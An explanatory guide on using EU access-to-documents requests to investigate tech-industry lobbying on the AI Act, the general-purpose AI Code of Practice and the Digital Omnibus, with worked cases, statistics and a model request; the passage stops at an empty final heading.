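# Using EU Access-to-Documents Requests to Investigate Lobbying on AI Rules

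## The right to EU documents and the AI rules it has been used to examine

Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 is the European Union's freedom-of-information law. It gives people a right to see documents held by three EU institutions: the European Commission, which proposes laws and oversees how they work in practice; the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect; and the Council, where ministers from the member states negotiate. Someone who makes a request under this law (an "access request") does not have to give a reason, and the institution can charge no more than the cost of copying.

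Campaign groups, journalists and some academics have used access requests to study how technology companies tried to shape the EU's rules on artificial intelligence. The main one is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a general law on AI that the Commission proposed in April 2021. While officials and politicians worked on it, companies and trade associations sent them lobby papers, which set out their positions and often propose legal wording. Companies publish some of these papers themselves. Access requests can reveal others, along with the minutes of meetings where lobbyists made the same case in person.

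### What the right covers

Article 2(3) of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) extends the right of access to every document an institution holds, meaning those "drawn up or received by it and in its possession". Article 3 defines a document as any content, whether on paper, in electronic form or as a recording, that concerns the policies, activities or decisions for which the institution is responsible.

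The word "received" makes the law useful for studying lobbying. If a company emails a position paper on the AI Act to an official in DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, the Commission has received the paper, holds it, and is responsible for the policy it discusses. Anyone with a right of access can then request it from the Commission. Lawmakers intended this result, and wrote in recital 10 of the regulation that access should cover documents the institutions receive as well as those they write.

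The institution decides whether to release a company's document, but under Article 4(4) it must first ask the company whether one of the law's exceptions applies, unless the answer is already clear. The European Commission's *Detailed rules for the application of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2024), adopted in December of that year, require the Commission to warn the company and wait ten working days before releasing a document over its explicit objection. The company can use that time to go to court.

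The right covers only existing documents held by an EU institution. A company's internal strategy memo is not an EU document if the company never sent it to an institution, and there is no document to request after a phone call if nobody took notes. Asking the Commission how many times it met a certain company is a request for information, which falls outside the regulation, and the Commission must refuse an application that would oblige it to create a new document. Anyone seeking papers that a company sent only to the Swedish or German government has to file a freedom-of-information request under that country's law.

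### From first request to court

The applicant submits an initial application in writing, in any official EU language, that is precise enough for the institution to identify the documents. Applications to the Commission go to the department that holds the documents, usually through an online portal. If the description is too vague, the institution must ask for more detail and help the applicant supply it, and the time limit for a reply does not start until the applicant answers. *Request for access to documents* (2026), a request for letters between the Commission and two consultancies, includes a typical notice saying that the Commission could not identify any document from the description and would close the case if it heard nothing within seven working days. For a very large request, the institution can look for a "fair solution", an informal arrangement in which the applicant agrees to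 narrow the request.

Once the institution registers the application, Article 7 gives it 15 working days to reply. It can extend this once, by another 15 working days, "in exceptional cases" and with detailed reasons, so the first stage can lawfully take at most six weeks. In *EU rules on CO2 emission* (2025), another request to the Commission, the Commission registered the application on 30 October 2025, and its reply was due on 20 November. It then extended the deadline to 11 December, writing that it had not yet gathered everything it needed for a full analysis.

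The institution may release the documents in full, release them with parts blacked out, or refuse. It must base any refusal on one of the exceptions in Article 4, such as personal data, commercial interests or a decision not yet made. The applicant then has 15 working days to file a confirmatory application, a formal demand that the institution reconsider. At the Commission, the file moves from the department that gave the first answer to the Secretariat-General, the Commission's central administration. The Secretariat-General reviews it, and the Secretary-General decides with the agreement of the Legal Service. The institution again has 15 working days to reply and may extend this once by another 15. The applicant cannot widen the request at this stage and must file a new one for anything else.

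If the institution misses the deadline for answering an initial application, the only consequence is that the applicant may make a confirmatory application. Article 8(3) treats a missed deadline at the confirmatory stage as a refusal, which the applicant can challenge like any other.

The applicant can take that challenge to the General Court or the European Ombudsman. The General Court, the EU court that hears such cases first, can annul the refusal. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, can find maladministration, meaning that the institution acted unlawfully or fell short of good administration, but cannot force it to release documents. If the institution uses every extension, an applicant who replies at once can bring the challenge after 60 working days, or about twelve weeks. Taking the full three weeks allowed for the confirmatory application brings the total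 to about fifteen weeks.

### Who may ask

Article 2(1) gives the right of access to every EU citizen, wherever they live, and to every person or organisation with a residence or registered office in a member state. Article 2(2) allows the institutions to extend this right to everyone else. The Commission did so until it changed its rules in December 2024. The environmental law charity ClientEarth writes in *New Commission rules undermine public access to environmental information* that it and other NGOs learned of the new rules only in late January, when the first refusals cited them. The rules apply only to the Commission, because Parliament and the Council each set their own.

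The Commission now checks whether applicants are eligible. According to its *Privacy statement* for access requests, applicants must supply a name, a postal address and their "EU country of nationality", and the Commission does not start work on a request until it has them. It may also ask for proof. The demand for an EU nationality is hard to reconcile with the regulation, under which residence is enough, so an American who lives in Berlin has the same right as a German.

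This restriction matters for AI governance research because many of the people who study the AI Act work in Britain or the United States. A British academic in London with no EU passport can no longer apply to the Commission, while an Irish colleague in the same office can. Researchers who are excluded can work with a co-author or partner organisation in the EU. They can also benefit from other people's requests, because Article 13 of the Commission's 2024 rules requires it to publish what it releases and prevents it from later refusing the same document to somebody else.

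The appeal stage has a similar barrier. In *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, the London campaign group Privacy International describes its August 2025 complaint to the Ombudsman, made after the Commission refused it documents about technology mergers. The Ombudsman found that the group could not bring the complaint because it is not based in the EU, but then opened an own-initiative inquiry into the same practices.

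### How many requests the Commission receives

The Commission has to publish yearly figures. In 2024 it registered 6,938 initial and 641 confirmatory applications, according to the European Commission's *Application in 2024 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2025). In 2025 it registered 6,434 initial and 697 confirmatory applications, according to the European Commission's *Application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026). Over five years, the numbers of initial and confirmatory applications have moved in opposite directions.

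| Year | Initial applications | Confirmatory applications | Confirmatory per 100 initial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,420 | 355 | 4.2 |
| 2022 | 7,410 | 418 | 5.6 |
| 2023 | 7,274 | 599 | 8.2 |
| 2024 | 6,938 | 641 | 9.2 |
| 2025 | 6,434 | 697 | 10.8 |

The last column is only a rough guide, since some confirmatory applications concern requests from the year before, but the rate has more than doubled. Stricter first replies, late replies and more persistent applicants may each be part of the reason. Late replies matter because an applicant who gets no reply by the deadline can also file a confirmatory application. We can't tell from the totals how much each factor contributed.

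Outright refusal is less common than partial release. In 2025 the Commission gave full access to 28.5% of the documents requested, partial access to 48.7%, and none to 22.8%. In 2024 it released 32.4% in full and refused 20.1%. In response to confirmatory applications in 2025, the Commission released more material from about two thirds of the documents it reviewed, although the addition can be as little as a few restored lines.

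According to the 2025 report, the Commission sent 1,937 replies outside the regulation that year, up from 1,321 in 2024, even though it received fewer applications. Their share of all replies rose from 19% to 30%. These included replies to requests for information, to applicants who never clarified what they wanted, and to applicants who did not meet the status or procedural requirements. The new eligibility and address rules probably account for some of the rise, since 2025 was their first full year, but the Commission does not break the number down.

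It also does not count requests about AI. The nearest proxy is the number sent to DG CNECT, which received roughly 555 initial applications in 2024 (8% of the total) and roughly 360 in 2025 (5.6%). That department also handles telecoms, online platforms and much else, so the number about AI must be a good deal smaller.

### The AI rules in question

Lobbying on AI continued after the AI Act passed, first over the instruments that put the Act into practice and then over a law that amends it.

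| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 2023 | Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate the final text |
| June 2024 | Parliament and Council complete the adoption of the Act, which enters into force on 1 August |
| September 2024 | Drafting of the Code of Practice begins |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
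| 27 July 2026 | The AI part of the Omnibus enters into force |
| 21 October 2026 | The Council agrees its position on the data and privacy part |

Where to send a request depends on which stage of the rule-making it concerns. Before April 2021 the Commission was drafting the AI Act alone, and its departments received most of the relevant documents. After that, companies also had to persuade Parliament and the national governments in the Council. In 2023 the three institutions negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The work returned to the Commission with the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that explains how providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), the kind of model behind chatbots, can meet their duties under the Act. The AI Office, a unit within DG CNECT, oversees both the Code and the GPAI rules.

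The Digital Omnibus, a set of proposals to amend several digital laws at once, has since split in two. The AI half began as the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) and is now law. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June, as the law firm Garrigues reported in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). The biggest change is a delay to the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI that employers use for hiring. The National Law Review explains that these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also softens the duty on companies to make sure that their staff understand AI, and bans AI systems that produce sexual images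 of real people without their consent.

The other half, on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents, is still under negotiation, so people can still request documents about it before the law is final. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the Council would enter trilogues, with the use of data for AI training among the subjects.

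The AI half also gives a sense of how the legal time limits compare with the pace of lawmaking. If the Commission had registered a request on the day it published the proposal, and both sides had used every day the regulation allows, the confirmatory decision would have been due around the middle of March 2026, allowing for the Christmas break. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its first amendments on 26 March. If both sides meet their deadlines, then, the procedure is just fast enough to inform a debate while it is still open, with about two weeks to spare, which a single missed deadline would use up.

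### The groups behind the requests

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne, appear often in work on AI lobbying. Their declared aim is to expose and reduce corporate influence on politics, and they make document requests to further that aim. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, published before the 2023 trilogues, combines research with campaigning. It presents documents the group obtained about the AI Act, urges "Let's not permit Big Tech to kill the AI Act in the dark," and asks readers to sign a petition for more open trilogues, which the group ran with LobbyControl.

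That aim is likely to affect which documents the groups request, which sentences they quote and how they describe the outcome. It gives much less reason to doubt that the documents are genuine, because they come from the institutions' own files and anyone else eligible can request them. Other organisations also rely on the groups' work. Privacy International, for instance, uses their figure for what the digital industry spends on lobbying in Brussels, more than €150 million a year.

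Anyone can read many of these requests on AsktheEU, a website run by Access Info Europe, a transparency group in Madrid. A user writes a request there, and the site forwards it to the institution and publishes the whole exchange, including deadline letters like those described above. LobbyControl's profile on the site, *Lobby Control*, lists about eleven requests, all about meetings with Google in 2023 and 2024. The record is partial because groups can also apply to an institution directly. Access Info Europe is also among the NGOs that have brought legal challenges against the Commission's December 2024 rules.

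On 10 March 2026, Parliament also called for an "ambitious" revision of the access rules, by 602 votes to 9, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament calls for "ambitious" revision of rules on access to documents* (2026). For now, the 2001 rules apply.

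## How requests are written, narrowed and combined with other sources

An applicant has to describe documents without having seen them. The Commission's published lists of meetings with lobbyists make this easier, because they give the date of each meeting, the officials who attended and the organisation they met. If members of a commissioner's cabinet (the commissioner's personal advisers) met Google on a certain day, somebody probably wrote a briefing beforehand and minutes afterwards, and Google may have emailed a lobby paper. The applicant can ask for all of these without knowing which exist.

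The lists also help a researcher decide which meetings to pursue. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, a report on the final negotiations over the AI Act, counts 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, and Google had ten with commissioners and their cabinets.

### One meeting at a time

LobbyControl works through such lists one entry at a time. Each request on its AsktheEU profile, *Lobby Control*, concerns a single Google meeting. Schenk (2024), in *2023-10-25 Meeting with Google*, asked on the group's behalf for all documents related to a meeting between Google and two named officials. The request specifies that "documents" should include correspondence, emails, minutes, handwritten or electronic notes, recordings, briefings, presentations and "lines to take" (the points officials prepare to make).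 *2024-04-09 Google Meeting* uses the same text with a different date and official.

Briefings are worth asking for by name because they can show what officials expected to hear at a meeting and how they planned to answer, while minutes record what people said. In *2024-02-16 Google Meeting* (2024), the Commission released its briefing for a meeting with Google in Munich.

On AsktheEU, applicants classify the results of their own requests. LobbyControl marked five of its requests as successful and three as partially successful, and has not classified the other three.

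Two European Commission rules from December 2024 affect how to use this method. The Commission committed to publishing minutes of lobbyists' meetings with commissioners, their cabinets and its managers, so an applicant should look for those first and use the request for everything else. The Commission also automatically deletes emails after six months unless an official has registered them, and officials do not have to register short-lived exchanges, such as those arranging meetings. LobbyControl asked about the October 2023 meeting almost a year after it took place. An applicant who waits that long today may find that some of the emails no longer exist.

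### Small requests and the objection to splitting

A request about one meeting is easier to process. Officials can tell which documents the applicant wants, so they don't need to ask for clarification. They also spend less time checking the documents and consulting the companies that wrote them when there are only a few. If one document causes a dispute, it delays only the few others in the same request.

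Small requests can take a long time. Schenk applied on 10 October 2024, and the Commission extended its deadline to 22 November because it had to examine "large files". According to LobbyControl's profile, the reply came on 30 January 2025, about ten weeks after that deadline. AsktheEU lists Duffy's similar request, *2023-06-26 Meeting with Google*, as long overdue. In *AI Act presentation* (2025), DG CNECT extended its deadline to 24 October 2025 before releasing one set of slides that the AI Office had presented to a working group in Parliament.

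Even if small requests work better, the Commission warns against splitting a large one into many parts. It cites a court case brought by the airline Ryanair as confirmation that applicants cannot evade Article 6(3), the provision on fair solutions, by splitting an application into "seemingly separate" parts. The warning appears in the Commission's explanation of why it demands postal addresses, which also says that it needs to check whether someone is splitting a request under several identities.

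The General Court's judgment in *Ryanair v Commission* (2010) is narrower than that. The airline had filed eight connected applications almost simultaneously, for 377 documents about alleged state aid at eight airports. The judges counted the applications together when deciding whether the Commission could extend its deadline at the confirmatory stage. They accepted one extension of 15 working days, rejected a second, and did not discuss Article 6(3).

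The European Ombudsman's December 2023 *Decision on how the European Medicines Agency (EMA) deals with requests* gives the Commission better support. It refers to earlier cases in which the Ombudsman let an institution treat several requests as one when the same person had made them close together and handling them all would have been an excessive burden.

The Commission does not always combine requests from the same applicant. It gave LobbyControl's requests about two Google meetings on 25 October 2023 consecutive case numbers, 2024/5405 and 2024/5406, but answered them a week apart. Each request concerned a different meeting with its own documents. An applicant who splits a request about one consultation into ten and files them all on the same morning has a weaker case for separate treatment.

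### Veale's request for the consultation replies

Some research questions need a large set of documents. For example, comparing what companies and public authorities wanted from the Code of Practice requires many replies to the same consultation.

In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, Michael Veale, a technology law academic in London, asked DG CNECT on 7 January 2025 for every reply to a consultation on general-purpose AI that the Commission had held in 2024. He expected no difficulty because the Commission had told respondents that it might publish their contributions.

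The first obstacle was the London address Veale gave. The Commission replied that it no longer accepted requests from people who were not EU citizens, and asked whether he was an EU citizen living abroad. Veale objected that the new rules were not yet in force, then withdrew the objection when he found that they were. The public exchange does not include an answer about his citizenship, but DG CNECT went on to handle the request.

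Veale then narrowed the request to 15 documents, using a breakdown of the replies by type of respondent. He chose all 11 replies from public authorities and one additional document from a GPAI provider. From about 60 replies by other industry organisations, he asked only for those of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE and the think tanks Bruegel and the Centre for Data Innovation.

DG CNECT sent 16 files, and Veale found that at least eight of the replies lacked their attachments. The consultation had let respondents upload a Word template instead of filling in the online survey, so in many cases the missing attachment contained the entire substance of the reply.

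Veale pointed this out and received no answer, so he filed a confirmatory application on 15 September 2025. The Commission's reply was due on 7 October, but it extended the deadline to 28 October and then missed it. On 10 November, ten months after the original request, DG CNECT registered the request again under a new case number, with a deadline of 1 December. Veale replied that this looked like an error, since he was still waiting for the overdue review. The Secretariat-General later sent him a letter about the original case, while DG CNECT extended the deadline in the new one to 22 December and missed that as well.

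The second registration was probably deliberate. Under the Commission's 2024 rules, if the Secretariat-General finds during a review that the Commission overlooked some documents in its first reply, the Commission must open a new initial application for them. This rule is meant to speed up the review of the documents already found, but it did little to help Veale, whose complaint was entirely about the missing attachments. He had to wait for another first reply before he could ask for a review of it.

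### How firm is the 15-document limit?

Robert Gorwa got a somewhat better result when he asked for the same replies one day after Veale, in *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*. When DG CNECT asked him to narrow the request, he chose the 22 documents from GPAI providers. He argued that officials had already identified these documents and did not need to consult the companies, which had agreed to possible publication when they took part. After two reminders, DG CNECT sent him one message with 5 attachments and another with 14. Some of these may be cover letters, but DG CNECT does not seem to have held him to 15 documents.

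Mateus Carvalho, who was researching public participation in EU policymaking, encountered the limit more directly. On 5 December 2025 he asked the AI Office for records of how the Code of Practice was drafted. He wanted lists of the participants, a presentation on how the Commission had selected them, the results of feedback surveys, and documents describing the work of two consultancies, Intellera Consulting and Wavestone. He also wanted the replies to the 2024 consultation that dealt with systemic risk, the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause.

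The Commission extended its deadline to 29 January 2026, missed it, and on 10 February proposed a fair solution. It asked Carvalho to state the objective of his request and to cut it to 15 documents. Carvalho had no duty to give reasons, and had already explained his project in his first message. The proposal was useful in one respect, because it told him what the Commission held:

| Documents | Approximate number |
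|---|---|
| General feedback forms on the first draft of the Code | 354 |
| General feedback forms on the second draft | 229 |
| General feedback forms on the third draft | 158 |
| Working Group 2 feedback forms on the second draft | 150 |
| Working Group 2 feedback forms on the third draft | 107 |
| Replies to the 2024 consultation | 427 |
| Lists of participants and workshop minutes | 7 |
| Progress reports, final report and contract | 8 |
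| Presentation on the selection process | 1 |

These add up to about 1,440 documents, so a limit of 15 would have given him roughly 1% of them.

Carvalho objected that the limit had no specific basis in EU legislation or case law, that it was too low for meaningful research, and that the Commission had agreed to release far more in other cases. He offered to take only the five sets of workshop minutes instead of all seven documents about participants, and to narrow the general feedback forms and the consultation replies to those about safety and security. He also told the Commission that it could take longer than 15 working days. DG CNECT then sent three messages, with 6, 2 and 9 attachments. One file can contain many forms, so we cannot tell from the number of attachments how many documents he received.

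Carvalho is right that the figure of 15 has no basis in the regulation. Neither Article 6(3) nor the Commission's rules mention a number. The Commission's rules allow it to narrow a request without the applicant's agreement, but only after it has studied the alternatives and explained why they would not work.

Under the European Ombudsman's decision on the medicines agency, an institution can make such a reduction only if it shows that examining the particular documents would take an unreasonable amount of work, has tried to consult the applicant, and has considered other ways of handling the request. The agency had limited every applicant to two documents per request and five requests in its queue, whatever the length or complexity of the documents. The Ombudsman called this arbitrary and found maladministration. The Commission's practice is less rigid, because it proposes 15 documents and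 the applicant can make a counter-offer. But the same criticism would apply if the Commission insisted on 15 in every case without estimating the work involved.

Carvalho's offer of more time could not have helped him, because under the Commission's rules a fair solution can change only the number and content of the documents. The rules also forbid late replies in batches, even when the applicant asks for them. ClientEarth challenged these and other rules in court in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025).

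How an applicant narrows a request also affects how much work is left. To find the consultation replies that discuss safety, somebody may have to open all 427. If the applicant chooses by type of respondent, as Veale and Gorwa did, or by organisation name, officials can select documents without reading them first. An applicant who expects to have to narrow a request can decide in advance which respondents matter most.

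### Papers sent to national governments

Companies also send lobby papers to the member states' governments, and a researcher can request those copies under national freedom-of-information laws. Sweden, which has had such a law since 1766, supplied much of the best material on the AI Act.

For *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers from the Swedish government that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states during the 2023 trilogues. It also obtained a 134-page document in which Meta proposed its own wording for dozens of articles. The group published the papers in full, so readers can check its quotations.

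Requests to Sweden also helped researchers see the Council's internal discussions. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, combines Commission documents with Council documents requested through Sweden's Permanent Representation, its diplomatic mission to the EU. The report reproduces part of the minutes of a May 2022 Council meeting at which governments discussed general-purpose AI.

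EU law places few limits on requests to national governments for company documents. Under Article 5 of Regulation 1049/2001, a government must normally consult the EU institution concerned before it releases a document that came from that institution. This duty does not apply to a document written by Google, although national exceptions to disclosure may. National law also decides who can apply, which lets some researchers outside the EU avoid the Commission's residence rule.

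The main weakness is that one government's files contain only what that government received. Papers sent to every member state should appear in the Swedish government's files, but a letter written only for the French or German government would not.

### Meeting records and interviews for Parliament

Access requests work less well for Parliament. Parliament has to answer them, but researchers cannot use them to make individual members (MEPs) disclose what happened in their meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore used the public records of meetings that MEPs register. Parltrack, a project that collects data on Parliament, automatically copied these records from Parliament's website for the group on 12 October 2023.

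The data contained 51,846 meetings, 12,924 of them from 2023. The group counted a meeting as AI-related if its title or a field for related subjects mentioned AI or a similar phrase in any language. It then used public information to sort the lobbyists into categories such as industry, trade associations, civil society and research.

This method found 277 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 185 (67%) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022. It misses meetings that MEPs did not register or described too vaguely, for instance as a talk about "digital policy". The increase could partly come from changes in what MEPs chose to register.

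These records show who met whom and when, but usually contain little about what they discussed. The group filled part of this gap with interviews. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, described her meetings with OpenAI and Microsoft, including one with members of Microsoft's ethics team in March 2023, the busiest month in the data, with 67 meetings on AI. The group also used an access request to obtain the minutes of a meeting between Microsoft and the Commission that month. It could then compare her recollection of Microsoft's arguments with an official record of what the company told the Commission.

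### A model request

The following request asks for documents about one meeting on GPAI. The company and the dates are invented.

> To DG CNECT, including the AI Office
>
> Under Regulation 1049/2001, I request the following documents about your meeting with Company X on 14 October 2026 concerning the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI:
>
> 1. the minutes, and any briefing, lines to take or presentation for the meeting;
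> 2. all emails and letters about the Code between DG CNECT and Company X from 1 to 31 October 2026;
> 3. all attachments to these documents, in any file format, including position papers and proposed wording.
>
> If an exception covers part of a document, please release the rest. You may remove the names of staff below director level. Please list any documents you withhold.

The applicant must add the personal details the Commission requires. Several applicants' postal addresses are visible on AsktheEU, so the Commission's own portal is safer if privacy matters.

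| Part of the request | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Named department | The request goes to the officials who hold the documents. |
| Date range | It keeps the request small but includes emails from before and after the meeting. The Commission searches only for documents that exist when it registers the request, so later ones need a new request. |
| Document types | Officials know to look for briefings and emails as well as minutes. |
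| Attachments | Lobbyists often put their proposed wording in a separate file, and Veale's first reply left such files out. |
| Partial access | Article 4(6) already requires it. Accepting the removal of junior officials' names may also save time, because a director can sign a reply that withholds only personal data the applicant did not ask for. Most other replies need the signature of the head of the department. |
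| List of withheld documents | The applicant needs to know what is missing in order to write a confirmatory application. |

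## What the documents showed and how far they prove influence

Reports on AI lobbying mix several kinds of source. A single page may cite a paper that the Commission disclosed, another obtained through Sweden, an interview, and a consultation reply published online. This mix makes it easy to overestimate what access requests have uncovered, and to confuse evidence that a company asked for something with evidence that officials acted because it asked.

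### Google and OpenAI in 2022

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI). In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed adding them. Google objected in a paper dated 11 July 2022, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Commission through an access request. Google wrote that GPAI systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the Act's requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". It wanted the duties to fall on companies that adapt a general model for a risky purpose.

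In December 2022 the Council adopted a position that left the details for the Commission to settle later. Corporate Europe Observatory called the delay a win for Big Tech. It acknowledged that the Council's secrecy made it hard to establish how the lobbying had worked, but wrote that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect". The US government raised objections similar to Google's in a paper it sent the Council in September 2022, and Microsoft made the same case in an open letter, which was available without an access request.

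A journalist's request to the Commission uncovered a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. Perrigo (2023) published it with the Time magazine article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI wrote in the paper that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself". The company asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed AI systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work.

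Parliament left that amendment out of the text it approved in June 2023. Perrigo calls this the final text, but it was Parliament's negotiating position for the trilogues that followed. The final AI Act does not treat such systems as high-risk by default either. Lawmakers also added an exemption for AI that merely assists human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Time that it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

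OpenAI replied that it had written the paper "at the request of policymakers in the E.U." and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI. In the Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting, which Perrigo also obtained, officials had already noted the company's concern that GPAI systems "would be included as high-risk systems".

The white paper is most useful as evidence of what OpenAI wanted in private. When Time published it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring world capitals and calling for AI regulation. His public position did not strictly contradict the paper, which OpenAI had written before it released ChatGPT. Still, readers can learn something about OpenAI by comparing the two, whether or not the paper changed the law.

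### What companies won and lost in the trilogues

The 134-page Meta document that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through Sweden copies the format of the table that trilogue negotiators work from. That table has three columns for the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council, and a fourth for the draft agreement. Meta kept the first three and filled the fourth with "Meta's suggestion", adding reasons for its changes.

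In one of the papers from Sweden, dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft asked governments to regulate only the most capable category of models. On 17 October, the press first reported that negotiators were considering such a category. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That seems likely, although the paper does not show who supplied the information.

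During the trilogues, the group also wrote that Big Tech had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for these models. We can now compare the demands the group quoted with the AI Act that Parliament and Council adopted in 2024.

| Demand in 2023 | Final AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google: cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | Duties for providers of GPAI models generally, whatever the use | Refused |
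| Google: no separate tier for the most advanced models | A separate tier for models with "systemic risk", with extra duties | Refused |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta: no disclosure rules on copyrighted training material | Providers must publish a summary of their training content | Refused |
| Google and Microsoft: transparency rules only for images, audio and video | Providers must also make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot | Refused |
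| Microsoft: remove references to independent experts | Providers must test the most advanced models, but the Act does not require independent experts | Granted |
| Microsoft: let companies judge whether their own system is high-risk, and show the assessment only on request | Companies may judge this themselves, but must register a system they consider exempt | Partly granted |

The companies lost on most of these points. They may still have had substantial influence, because a refused demand can move a compromise toward the company's position, and these rules are weaker in several ways than what campaigners wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory later concluded that the December 2023 deal "severely watered down" most binding duties on GPAI. But six demands that a campaign group chose to quote are a poor sample for measuring the companies' success. Meta's table would be a much better one. A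 researcher could score every suggestion in it against the final Act, then do the same for the suggestions of a consumer or civil rights group.

The interests of national governments also make influence harder to prove. France hoped that the start-up Mistral AI would become a European rival to ChatGPT, and late in the trilogues France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of the AI models behind such chatbots. Some of the weakening that benefited Google may have happened because France wanted to protect Mistral.

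### Trade officials and source code

Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, used an access request to study pressure from inside the Commission. The documents include several requests about the draft AI Act from the Commission's trade department to its digital policy department. According to Euractiv's article on the results, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, the Commission narrowed the access that public authorities and outside auditors would have to an AI system's source code because of a digital trade agreement.

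Agreements of this kind typically stop governments from demanding a company's source code, with some exceptions. The University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021) summarises a study that Irion presented to MEPs and the Commission in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the Act. She concluded that the EU's position on source code in trade talks limited its ability to regulate AI in consumers' interests.

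These papers are closer to evidence of a cause than anything Google or OpenAI sent, because they record what officials asked other officials to change. They also point to a cause other than direct lobbying on the AI Act. Companies may have lobbied for the trade clauses in the first place, but showing that would take a separate investigation. (An NGO that asked for the trade department's AI Act papers ended up complaining to the European Ombudsman.)

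### The Code of Practice and the discrimination clause

In April 2025 the two campaign groups published an investigation of the Code, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. They used interviews and confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. The groups write that they have "seen" these papers but do not explain how, so the papers could have come from a leak or a national freedom-of-information request. They also quote a paper that the trade association BusinessEurope sent to a Swedish ministry, and that document at least could plausibly have come from a Swedish request.

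The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, divided risks into two lists. Providers of the most capable models had to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" on the first list, such as nuclear risks or a loss of human oversight. Considering the additional risks on the second list was optional. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the first list to the second.

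The third draft, from March 2025, made this change. Providers had to consider discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The same draft softened the rules on copyright, which Google and Microsoft had also criticised. It replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on third-party datasets with a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

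The final Code did not put discrimination back on the mandatory list. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination could count as one of these, but the provider is the first to judge whether it does.

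At a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that model providers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders" in the drafting. Providers were outnumbered, since the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations and only a few dozen of them were model providers. But they had better access to the experts who chaired the drafting, through separate workshops that the other 350 or so organisations could not attend. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. In larger meetings they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves.

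The investigation also covered the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process and whose records Carvalho later requested. Microsoft had given one of them, Wavestone, a partner award at the end of 2024. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing customer privacy. The Commission and the AI Office did not reply before publication.

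### The Digital Omnibus

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals with what industry had asked for. Access requests played a small part in it. Most of the industry quotations link to replies in the Commission's public consultation or to papers in the German parliament's lobby register. A few link to papers on Corporate Europe Observatory's website, including a letter from the trade association Dot Europe to the Danish government.

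Some of the Commission's proposals closely match what industry had requested. Google asked the Commission to let developers of all AI systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, which the AI Act allowed only for high-risk systems. According to the groups, the Commission proposed this extension. DigitalEurope and Dot Europe wanted to end the duty to register systems that companies consider exempt from the high-risk rules. That duty had survived the trilogues, but the Commission proposed deleting it.

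Other matches are looser than the groups suggest. The data protection regulation lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them, and lets the company refuse excessive requests. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse when answering would take "a disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting them refuse when somebody abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Both changes would weaken the same sentence of the regulation, but a company could be allowed to refuse a request under one and not the other. The German government had also lobbied for the change.

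The groups themselves doubt that technology companies were behind every proposal. They write that insurance lobbying was probably the main factor in the proposal on automated decisions, such as a computer's refusal of a loan. Insurance Europe had asked the Commission to make clear that the existing law gives people a right and does not ban such decisions in advance. The technology association CCIA had complained only that several laws define automated decisions in overlapping ways. Technology companies may still benefit from the change, but that would not prove they obtained it.

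### The copied data-centre clause

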